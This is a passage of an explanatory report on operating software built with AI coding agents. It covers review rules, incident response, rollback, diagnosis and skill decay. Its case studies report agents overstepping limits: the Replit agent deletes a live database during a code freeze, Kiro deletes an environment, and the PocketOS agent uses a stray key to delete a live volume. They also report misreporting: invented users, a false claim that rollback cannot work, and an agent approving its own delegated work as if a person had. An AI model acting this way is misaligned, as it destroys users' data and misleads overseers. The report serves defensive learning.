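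The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, also based on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. NDTV reported another set of rules, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers working on these systems had to get two people to review each change, document it in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction" and promised more lasting safeguards, some based on fixed rules and some on AI agents.

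Amazon disputed much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread so far. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

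The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A briefing note for an internal meeting reportedly blamed "GenAI-assisted changes", a phrase that Roytburg says Amazon deleted before the meeting. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice makes an AI-assisted change, even if he writes every line himself. A rule that two people must review any change to 335 systems applies whether or not the engineer used AI. So Amazon could have introduced the reset and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI users. The report of senior sign-off is harder to reconcile with the denial, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the documents.

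More reviewers would not necessarily have prevented these outages. The internal documents reportedly attribute the 5 March outage to a change that someone released without the formal documentation and approval process. Requiring a second reviewer would not stop such a change unless the release system also blocked changes without both approvals. The incident that Amazon did link to an AI tool began when an engineer trusted bad advice. A reviewer might have questioned the resulting change, but only if she knew that the wiki was out of date.

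Senior sign-off would also have taken a lot of senior engineers' time. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, and that one employee complained the workload was becoming untenable. The layoffs covered many kinds of corporate job, so the total doesn't show how many senior engineers remained to do the reviews.

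Amazon's 90-day reset began in March and would have ended in June, but the company doesn't appear to have published the results. Counting reviews wouldn't show whether the reset worked. A memo to Amazon's engineers, published in October in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), called counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures, even though Amazon had found that they correlate well with the results it cares about. A fair test would compare the change in outages and lost orders on the 335 systems after the reset with the change on similar systems that kept the old rules.

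## Detecting harm, stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Some faulty changes get through any review, and an agent can also do damage by running a command that no one reviews. The loss then depends on how soon someone notices the damage and how much of it the team can undo.

### From the alert to a working service

Suppose the online shop's agent runs its clean-up command on the live database instead of the test one and starts deleting real orders in batches at 2 p.m. The on-call responder must complete seven steps.

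1. Alert or complaint. A shop with missing orders may still load quickly and show no errors, so alerts on errors and response times stay silent. An alert on the number of open orders would go off within minutes. Without one, the first sign may be a customer asking where her order went, and whoever answers her has to know how to reach the responder.
2. Confirmation. The responder counts the orders in the database and compares them with the payment records. The agent's own report is no help here, because it may state that the test data is now clean. She also shouldn't wait for certainty before pausing the agent. If it deletes 50 orders a minute, ten minutes of checking cost 500 orders, while pausing a harmless agent costs ten minutes of its work.
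3. Stopping the run. Interrupting the agent prevents new steps, but a command that it has already sent to the database may keep running. So may a scheduled job or another agent that it started. The responder therefore watches the database until the deletions end.
4. Withdrawing access. A colleague or a schedule could restart the agent, and its keys (passwords for programs) would still work. The responder disables its account and every key it could have read. If the checkout page uses one of those keys, this also takes the shop offline, which is a good reason to give each agent a key of its own. Todd Thiemann, an analyst quoted in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, counts such accounts and keys among the things a company may need for its recovery, so someone has to be able to issue new ones.
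5. Preserving records. She copies the task, the agent's log and the database's own logs, and saves the damaged database as it is. A rollback may overwrite all of this. The team needs it to work out which orders are missing and, later, to find the cause.
6. Rollback. Code, configuration and data need separate decisions. Yesterday's code won't bring back a single order, so here the team would copy the deleted orders from a backup into the live database, as the database expert did with the missing addresses.
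7. Checking the restored state. Someone compares the orders with the payments again, opens a few orders that staff remember and places a test order. When his course platform came back, Grigorev counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of students' answers. A count like that shows that a lot of data has returned. It shows that nothing is missing only if someone knows what the number was before.

Responders should stop the agent before saving the records, because the damage keeps growing while it runs. If there are two responders, one can start copying logs while the other cuts off the agent's access.

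### What a team can reverse

| What the agent changed | Way back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Return to the earlier version | Anything the faulty code did while it ran |
| Configuration | Restore the old settings, if someone recorded them | The effects of the wrong settings |
| Data with a separate backup | Restore the backup | The loss of everything entered since the backup |
| Data without a backup | Rebuild it from other records, if there are any | Gaps and mistakes |
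| Messages sent | Send a correction | The recipients have read the original |
| Secrets exposed | Replace the password or key | Whatever someone copied or did before that |

If an agent emails 5,000 customers that their orders are cancelled, engineers can fix the program in minutes, but some customers will already have bought the product elsewhere. Similarly, changing a database password locks out anyone who saw the old one, but it doesn't undo their downloads of customer records. When an agent sends a harmful message or exposes a secret, a fast response limits how far the harm spreads, but only preventing the action gives full protection.

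Lost data is harder to classify because people can sometimes recreate it with a lot of work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the producers have to edit the whole season again. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor" and denies that AI was the cause. Whoever deleted the files, the team kept its footage but lost its editing work. A software team that loses its database but keeps its code and payment records is in much the same position.

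### How much disruption to expect

A team can estimate how much disruption its changes will cause by multiplying three numbers:

expected hours of disruption = changes × probability that a change fails × hours to restore service

If a team makes 100 changes a week, each change has a 2% chance of failure and each failure takes one hour to fix, the team should expect 100 × 0.02 × 1 = 2 hours of disruption a week. If agents help it make 200 changes a week, and the failure rate and time to restore service stay the same, it should expect 4 hours. To keep disruption at 2 hours, it would have to restore service in 30 minutes or halve the failure rate to 1%. The company that He and colleagues studied roughly doubled its pull requests per developer, so it would have faced this choice if its failure rate and time to restore service had stayed the same.

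Time to restore is measured from the start of the failure, so it includes the time before anyone notices. Suppose a team wants to cut its time to restore from an hour to 30 minutes. The hour consists of 35 minutes before anyone notices, 5 minutes to confirm the fault and stop the agent, and 20 minutes to roll back and check the result. Even if the rollback and check were instant, restoring would still take 40 minutes. With a better alert that cut the unnoticed time to 5 minutes, the team would meet its target without speeding up the repair.

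Two hours a week is an average. If each change fails independently, about 13% of weeks at 100 changes will have no failures, and about one week in 20 will have five or more, which the on-call rota also has to cover. Rare long outages raise the average too. If 99 of 100 failures last an hour and one lasts 24, the average is 1.23 hours, and the expected disruption rises from 2 hours a week to almost 2.5.

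The formula counts an hour in which 5% of customers can't pay the same as an hour in which nobody can, so teams that release to a few servers first should weight each failure by the share of customers it affects. The formula also leaves out commands that an agent runs outside any release, such as the shop's clean-up, and it doesn't measure lost data. If an agent erased three years of orders and the shop reopened within an hour with an empty database, the formula would count one hour.

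### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software for its users. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and according to SaaStr he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and no technical control blocked the agent's access to the database, which the app used for both development and live data.

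Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin found the deletion himself. By then the command had finished, so he could not stop it.

Replit's built-in rollback, which Lemkin almost didn't use, made recovery possible. The agent had told him that it had destroyed every version and that rollback couldn't restore databases, but he tried a rollback anyway. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his 18 July post reporting that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually", which may just mean that he started the rollback himself.

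Replit's introductory documentation, quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback includes database changes, so the user could have checked there whether the data was recoverable. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. An agent that has just caused damage is a poor source on whether the damage is permanent, because its answer may be a guess. The person in charge should check the provider's documentation, or ask the provider, before giving up on the data or trying something riskier.

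According to the same documentation, Replit's rollback discards every change after the chosen point, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. Records therefore have to be saved before the rollback, because a user who hasn't saved the conversation elsewhere may lose the best record of what the agent did. Lemkin had posted screenshots of his. LatestLY also reports that the agent had made up 4,000 users, so a count of users after the rollback could have looked right even if it included fake ones. Opening a few records that Lemkin knew to be real would have been a better check.

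Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable". Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, gave the agent access to the documentation and promised a mode in which it could only plan. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction and nobody is watching.

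### The Kiro outage

Amazon and the Financial Times have given different accounts of an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

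Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

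These accounts are largely compatible, because the newspaper describes what the agent chose to do and Amazon describes why it was able to do it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. But a person is less likely to delete a working environment to fix it, so overly broad permissions that pose little risk when given to an engineer may be dangerous when given to an agent.

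Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about how long the outage lasted. Amazon called it "brief" without giving a figure, while the newspaper reported 13 hours, which is long even for a minor service. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. How much AI contributed to it remains unclear.

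Amazon didn't explain in its statement who noticed the December fault, what stopped it or how engineers restored the service. The lack of customer inquiries suggests that customers didn't alert the company. If Kiro did set out to delete and recreate the environment, engineers probably recovered by finishing the recreation, which is possible when they keep a full description of the environment outside it. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which makes another such outage less likely but wouldn't help engineers recover from one faster.

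### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and its hosting provider, Railway, have both published accounts of the loss at PocketOS. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway.

On 24 April 2026, an agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. It used a key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. Anyone trying to withdraw the agent's access would therefore have missed this key unless they had searched for every key the agent could reach.

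The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop the agent. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so the backups appeared to be gone too.

More than 30 hours later, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. He had restored a three-month-old backup, but when people came to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up recently were missing from the restored database but still in the payment system, which kept billing them. The service was running again by then, but its data was wrong, so a team that counted it as restored at that point would have badly underestimated the recovery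 time.

Railway restored the data from its disaster backups, which it keeps at another site whether or not the customer has set up backups. The restoration reportedly took no more than 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had reached Crane, so most of the delay seems to have come from Crane waiting for an answer from someone who could use those backups. A team can shorten this wait by finding out in advance how to reach its provider in an emergency and what the provider can restore.

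PocketOS could have undone the deletion within 48 hours if the agent had made it on Railway's website, but deletions through Railway's API took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks about a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. Agents mostly use the API, so they were working without the 48-hour delay. After the PocketOS loss, Railway extended the delay to API deletions and to backups.

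The delay protects only whole volumes. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer had erased tables inside a database and asked for the same help as PocketOS. Someone replied that these were "two very different scenarios", because the snapshot that let PocketOS recover protects against the deletion of a volume. If that is right, it would not restore orders that an agent deleted inside a working database like the shop's. The shop would need to back up the database's contents often enough that it could bear to lose everything since the last backup.

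At Replit, at PocketOS and on Grigorev's course platform, the deletion was complete before the owner knew about it, so stopping the agent saved nothing. A stop button helps with ongoing damage, such as deletions in batches or a stream of wrong emails. To limit the damage from a single destructive command, a team depends on a delay before the deletion takes effect and on copies that the command can't reach. Replit's stored checkpoints, the copy at Railway's other site and the hidden copy at Grigorev's cloud provider were all out of the command's reach, but neither Crane nor Grigorev had arranged this himself.

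Grigorev blames himself for relying on backups without fully testing that he could restore them. He now keeps some backups outside Terraform's management, so that a Terraform command can't delete them along with the database. Each night, a program builds a new database from the latest automatic backup and runs a simple query on it. This takes 20 to 30 minutes and leaves him with a recent copy that he can start if the live database fails. The query shows that the copy can be read, but it wouldn't reveal whether half the rows were missing.

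### When the safeguards fail

A backup can also fail while every monitor shows it as working. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and notes for a healthcare practice. Its operator had no formal training in software and built it with coding agents, while other agents reviewed the code. She tested each change in a private copy and approved every release, and the agents couldn't access the live data. The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

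Trying things out worked well for pages and procedures that she could see. The clearest failures were in background functions, where she depended on what software reported:

- Backups. Several monitors checked that intermediate steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed at the end.
- Audits. One audit stopped running, and nothing reported this as a failure.
- Monitoring. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 18 of 20 checks pass and the other two never run, such a report shows 100%, though only 90% of the checks have passed.
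- Automated recovery. A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. Ferris and Bonilla consider this the most consequential of the incidents.

This study covers one operator and one platform, so it can't show how common such failures are. The operator helped to create both the system and its checks, which may have made her account too favourable. Such a bias would tend to hide failures, and the researchers relied on concrete incidents and checked the interviews against the records where they could, so the study is fairly good evidence that these failures happen. It is weak evidence that the operator's way of working prevents other failures, because of the possible bias and because there was no comparison with a team that worked differently.

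It also shows how little we can learn from the number of checks. The researchers compared the operator's checks with 84 items from security standards and health-privacy rules, and found that 69 of them (82%) had a corresponding check. They caution that this doesn't prove the platform is secure. The backup monitors would also have counted as coverage until someone needed a backup and discovered the problem.

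Automated recovery needs particular caution because it acts without waiting for anyone. Suppose the shop's monitor restarts any import of orders that runs for more than 30 minutes. On a busy day the import needs 45 minutes, so the monitor counts each run as a failure and restarts it. The import never finishes, and more orders are waiting after every restart. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that a check's authority should be limited enough that a wrong result can't immediately trigger harmful action. The shop could allow one automatic restart and then call the on-call responder, who can see that the import is slow and let it run.

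Before trusting a passing test, the operator had the failure it targeted recreated on purpose and confirmed that the test then failed. Teams can check their safeguards the same way, for example by switching off one night's backup and seeing whether the alert arrives by morning.

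## Taking over and diagnosing an incident

When an on-call responder takes over from an agent or an automatic recovery system, the software has usually already tried to fix the problem. She therefore has to deal with both the original fault and any side effects of those attempts.

### What the responder has to find out

Suppose the shop's monitor has restarted the slow import of orders once, without success, and calls the responder at 2 a.m. She needs to know four things before she can change anything safely:

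- Present state. Can customers order right now, and is the problem getting worse? The alert that woke her describes the moment it went off, which may be 20 minutes ago.
- Recent changes. Which releases, settings and data changes went live in the past day, including those that agents made?
- Attempts so far. What did the monitor or the agent try, what happened, and is anything still running? A restart may also have wiped the error messages she needs.
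- Dependencies. Which parts of the system rely on which? The import may be slow only because a warehouse report is overloading the database they share.

Automation can also hide a fault until it becomes severe. *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk by Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, gives the example of an aircraft with a faulty rudder. The autopilot keeps the plane straight by correcting more and more, then switches off when it reaches its limit. The plane suddenly swerves, though the pilots had noticed nothing unusual. Cloud services that add servers automatically can hide a growing problem in the same way. If an online shop normally runs on 10 servers and now needs 40, something is wrong even though its pages still load quickly. The responder therefore needs the history of the past few hours as well as the current readings.

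### The out-of-the-loop problem

People often perform worse when they take over a task that automation had been doing, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge to a decision. They varied how much of the decision-making participants left to the program. Then the program failed, and participants had to decide without it.

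Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what a system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. The amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. For example, someone who watches a program plan a route can take in the answer without comparing the options, which they would have to do if they planned it themselves. If Endsley and Kiris are right, showing an agent owner more of the agent's output won't help much unless she also has to make some of the choices.

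Other evidence is less consistent. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a later paper, notes that few studies had systematically tested different degrees of automation and that their results were mixed. Onnasch and colleagues later found that situation awareness tended to fall with more automation, though the results varied between experiments. A slower navigation decision is also a much smaller problem than a long outage, so this first experiment can't show how many minutes a software team would lose.

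An owner who has been watching an agent is in roughly the same position as the participants. The on-call responder was asleep, so she is further out of the loop. She will be slow at first because she has no information, which a good summary can partly fix. Great Circle (2026) points out that operators of automated systems also get less practice over time at handling such situations.

### Code that no colleague wrote

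Once the responder knows what is failing, she has to find out why. If a colleague wrote the code, she can ask him what he was trying to do, but the owner of an agent's change may have approved it without learning how it works. USENIX's *From Vibes to Outages*, the summary of a talk by an employee of the incident-software company Rootly, warns that developers are becoming less familiar with their own code and that large releases make debugging harder.

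A fault is easier to trace in a small release. If the release contains one change, the responder knows which one to suspect. If it contains 40, she can remove half of them, see whether the fault disappears, and repeat with the half that contains the faulty change. This search takes up to six tests, or an hour at ten minutes each, and works only if a single change is at fault and the changes don't depend on one another.

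Unfamiliar code is an old problem, since people leave companies and an engineer may not remember after two years why she wrote a line. An agent can explain code at 2 a.m., when a human author would be asleep. But when an agent explains code afterwards, it reconstructs the explanation from the code, which often doesn't contain the reason for a decision. For example, a responder might find a two-second delay before each order confirmation. Removing it might make the shop faster, or it might bring back an old fault that charged customers twice.

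Four records would help her decide:

- The agent's task shows whether the owner asked for the delay.
- The log of its actions shows commands that left no trace in the code, such as a change to the database.
- The reason for the change explains which problem the delay was meant to solve. The agent should write it down when it makes the change, and the owner should correct it if it is wrong.
- A named owner gives the responder someone to wake if the other records don't answer her question.

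The records must also distinguish a person's approval from an agent's. Reed describes an engineer who told Claude to confirm with him before changing a phrase in an app. Claude gave the job to a second agent and then approved that agent's work itself. The log would then contain an approval that no person had given. Reed also describes engineers who asked an AI tool to copy one missing feature from the Java version of a service to the Go version, and the new code caused another incident. A repair made during an incident therefore needs the same records as any other change.

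For analysis after an incident, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also considers training, development and design choices that make an agent prone to failure. A responder can't change these during the incident, but if they contributed to it, fixing the faulty line of code won't prevent the next one.

### A vendor's survey on debugging

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey from July and August 2026 in which 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. Most (93%) said that an AI hallucination, a false statement by a model, had led to a wrong diagnosis. They also said that engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it.

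Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging tools and benefits if companies believe that debugging has become the main problem. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), an independent firm, Coleman Parkes, carried out the survey. That makes manipulated answers less likely, but the questions could still favor the sponsor. The 300 respondents were senior leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software, where debugging is probably harder than elsewhere.

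AI tools may also play a part in only a small share of incidents, despite the 81% figure. If a large company has 20 incidents in six months and each independently has an 8% chance of involving AI tools, the chance of at least one such incident is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. Similarly, 93% of leaders could remember one wrong diagnosis each even if most diagnoses were right.

The hours are managers' estimates of other people's time, and there is no comparable figure from before the companies adopted AI, when engineers may also have spent more time debugging than writing code. The survey is reasonable evidence that leaders at such companies see a problem with understanding AI-written code, but weak evidence of how much of the problem AI caused.

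*AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* (Knowles, 2026) describes a similar survey of 200 engineers and managers by Lightrun, another vendor. Lightrun reported that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production. This survey has the same weakness, so the two together are not much stronger evidence than one.

### When the AI's prediction is wrong

An AI tool can also help with the diagnosis, and the responder then has to judge its advice. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University that measured how such advice affects nurses. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked with no AI help, with a predicted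 risk that the patient would need emergency attention, with highlighted data and notes, or with both the prediction and the notes.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages appear to refer to how well participants told emergencies from other cases. For example, if participants without AI rated emergencies 3 points higher than stable patients on average, good predictions would widen this gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. A 100% loss would close the gap, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so that participants worried more about the stable patients.

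Participants didn't reliably recognise whether a prediction was right, and adding the highlighted data made no significant difference. Responders may therefore miss a wrong diagnosis even when the evidence is shown next to it.

Experts sometimes trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's background did.

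A responder can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose she thinks an overloaded payment service and a full disk are equally likely causes, then sees a graph that makes the overload four times as likely as the full disk. She should now be 80% sure that the overload is the cause. If an agent reads the same graph and also blames the overload, she has learned very little. But if she counts its opinion as separate evidence of equal strength, she will be 94% sure.

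An agent could withhold diagnoses it has little confidence in. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) studied 259 clinicians and found that hiding potentially unreliable predictions reduced the harm that inaccurate predictions did to their decisions. This works only if the system can identify which of its predictions are unreliable, so it doesn't protect against wrong diagnoses in which the agent has high confidence.

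The nurse study's percentages don't apply to engineers. Most participants were students, they rated written cases, and the largest effects came from the best and worst predictions rather than typical ones. Participants also couldn't examine the patient again, whereas an engineer can query a database, place a test order or undo a change and see what happens. The direction of the effect probably does apply to engineers, especially a tired responder who takes the agent's advice without running any of those tests.

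### Agents that investigate incidents

In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) tested an agent on live incidents at AWS. Over 17 weeks, it handled 232 tickets for a team of eight on-call engineers. For each new ticket, it first searched the team's runbooks (written instructions for known faults). It could then search logs and past tickets before posting an assessment, and the engineers decided what to do. In the trial's second phase, the agent also compared its first assessment with the eventual fix and suggested additions to the runbooks.

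The agent posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds, far faster than a person could read the same material. D'Antonio and Xie also report that incidents were resolved faster, but their weekly figures don't support this over the whole study. Alarm tickets stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 days in the second, and customer tickets for 7.8 and 9.6 days. The study had no comparison group and no measurements from before the agent arrived, so it can't show whether tickets would have taken longer without the agent.

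Saving half an hour of searching makes little difference to a ticket that stays open for four days. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that many outside factors affect resolution time and say they would have liked to measure time to diagnosis instead. Time to diagnosis would better measure what the agent was supposed to speed up.

There is better evidence that AI systems can gather information about an incident than that they can identify its cause. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of such systems, distinguishes the two tasks in RCACopilot, which collects diagnostic data through predefined steps and then uses a language model to predict the type of cause. Engineers have used the collection part in production for longer than the prediction part, so the collection part's record shouldn't count as evidence for the predictions.

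Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Anthropic's Claude running, reports a similar difference in his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. He rates AI as superhuman at observing logs and traces but says it still struggles to tell causes from correlations. daily.dev's summary of a news report on the talk describes a case where Claude mistook a broken cache for a lack of capacity. A cache stores results so that servers don't have to compute them again, so when it breaks, the servers get more work, as if too many customers had arrived. Adding servers would then relieve the load but leave the cache broken. Palcuie works for the company that makes Claude, so he had little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

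### Whether people are left with the hardest incidents

In August 2026, Uptime Labs, a company that trains incident responders, hosted a discussion about how people's work changes as agents take over routine incidents. According to InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, the discussion's central argument was that organisations should introduce AI deliberately. The article also highlighted the "leftover principle", which resembles Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks. When automation handles the routine incidents, people are left with the unusual, ambiguous and difficult ones. They also get less practice and join late, after the AI has done much of the investigation, yet they remain accountable for decisions that they may no longer have the expertise to make.

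Suppose a team has 100 incidents a year, 90 routine and 10 hard, and agents resolve 80 of the routine ones. People now handle 20 incidents, half of them hard, compared with a tenth before. The work feels harder, but the number of hard incidents hasn't changed, and the engineers have 80 fewer interruptions. If the agents' extra code doubles both kinds of incident, however, people will face 20 hard ones a year. So the leftover principle alone doesn't show that a team is worse off. That depends on whether the number of hard incidents grows and whether people get worse at handling them.

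Agents may also make hard incidents easier by gathering evidence in seconds, a claim supported by D'Antonio and Xie and by Palcuie. There is much less support for the idea that agents can solve new kinds of failure themselves. In D'Antonio and Xie's study, the agent contributed little when the cause was entirely new. In one case, a faulty internal library caused an incident that no runbook covered. The agent found a loosely related runbook on dependency problems, which wasn't much use, and the on-call engineer solved the incident by intuition.

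This is weak evidence about agents in general. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models had long overtaken by October 2026, and they told the agent to consult the runbooks first. An agent instructed this way is bound to do best on faults that are already documented. A fair test would introduce new kinds of fault into a realistic system and compare people alone, current agents alone, and people who take over from agents.

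Even if agents solve half of the hard incidents, people will still have to handle the other half, which will probably be more difficult. Gathering evidence quickly helps with these incidents only if the responder gets the evidence in a form she can use and check.

### A handover at 1:30 a.m.

At 1:05 a.m., payments at the online shop slow down, and an agent starts to investigate. At 1:10 it switches on detailed logging in the payment service. By 1:25 the log has filled the disk, and most payments fail. At 1:30 the agent calls the on-call responder, says with high confidence that an overload is the cause, and recommends restarting the payment service.

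D'Antonio and Xie's template for an agent's report is a good starting point. It covers the problem and its effect on the business, the steps of the investigation and their results, the cause with a confidence level and evidence, the recommended actions, and a way to verify the repair. The brief in *ARGUS* (2026), an agent that diagnoses faults in server clusters, also lists how many calls the agent made to each tool and how much of the evidence it covered. The *ARGUS* evaluation included only ten diagnoses and interviews with six on-call engineers, so it can't show whether the format speeds up repairs.

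An agent that can change the live system needs to report more than this. Its summary should contain:

- what is failing, since when, for how many customers, and when the agent last checked
- every change the agent made, with the time, the result, whether it is still in effect and how to reverse it
- other recent changes and their owners
- the evidence, with links to the original logs
- the most likely cause, the agent's confidence in it, and any evidence against it
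- other causes it considered, and anything it couldn't check
- the recommended next step, what that could damage, and how to tell whether it worked
- the owner of the agent's task and an expert on the affected system

People tend to agree with a diagnosis they see before forming their own, so they should see the evidence first.

The responder should check two of these facts without relying on anything the agent wrote: the present state of the service and the changes the agent made. The choice of repair depends on both, and she can check them in a few minutes. To check the present state, she places a test order and looks at the payment provider's records. She finds that about a third of payments still succeed, so a restart would interrupt them. To check the agent's changes, she reads the platform's record of configuration changes and finds the new logging setting from 1:10, which leads her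 to the disk.

The responder switches off the detailed logging and moves the log to another disk, because it may still contain the reason for the original slowdown. Payments succeed again but are as slow as they were at 1:05. She can now let the agent search for the first fault, with read-only access to the system.

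## How skills decline when automation does the work

The responder at the online shop traced the failed payments to a full disk because she knew that detailed logging uses up disk space and where the platform records changes to settings. If agents had done nearly all such investigations for two years, she might have forgotten this or never learned it. Bainbridge expected plant operators to lose their skills in this way. Psychologists have measured how much skill people lose when they stop practising, and recent experiments have measured how AI help affects people who are learning to program.

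### Three kinds of loss

People often use the word "deskilling" for several different problems. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it both for losing existing skills and for failing to develop skills in the first place. These two problems affect different people and need different evidence. Engineers can also lose familiarity with a particular system without any decline in their general skills.

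| Loss | Example at the shop | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of a skill once held | An engineer who used to trace slow database queries can no longer do it | She does worse than before on a test without AI, and colleagues who kept practising don't |
| Failure to acquire a skill | A new engineer has always had an agent trace them | Researchers assign learners to AI or no AI at random, and the AI group does worse on a later test without it |
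| Outdated knowledge of a system | An engineer traces queries well, but agents have rewritten the order database since she last looked | She does well on the old version and badly on the new one, then catches up after reading about the changes |

The comparison with colleagues is important. If an engineer's score falls from 80 to 70, and the scores of colleagues who worked by hand fall just as much, the second test was probably harder. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for what a person can do unaided before a period of AI use, and K₁ for what she can do afterwards. The change is

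ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Suppose one beginner improves from 20 to 40 with AI help, while an equally able one improves from 20 to 60 without it. ΔK is positive for both, but the first beginner learned 20 points less because of the help. Fan treats the work that people produce with AI as a separate quantity, because it can improve while ΔK is zero or negative. A company that looks only at finished code could therefore miss a loss of skill.

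Outdated knowledge is probably the easiest loss to repair, since the engineer only has to find out what changed. It may also build up fastest. Pull requests tripled at the company that He and colleagues studied, so an engineer returning from a month's leave would have had about three times as many changes to catch up on.

### Skills that people stop using

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from about 50 papers. In a typical study, people learned a skill, took a test, stopped using the skill and took the test again. The researchers expressed the change as an effect size, d:

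d = (average score at the later test − average score straight after training) ÷ standard deviation

The average d across all the results was −0.95, where a negative d means that people got worse. People lost almost no skill in the first day. After more than a year without practice, d was −1.4 in the abstract and about −1.27 in the detailed results.

If scores follow a normal curve, a d of −1.4 means the average person did worse after a year than about 92% of people had done right after training. The paper's phrase "less than 92% of their performance level" sounds like a loss of about 8% and is probably a slip. An effect size alone doesn't show what percentage of a skill someone has lost.

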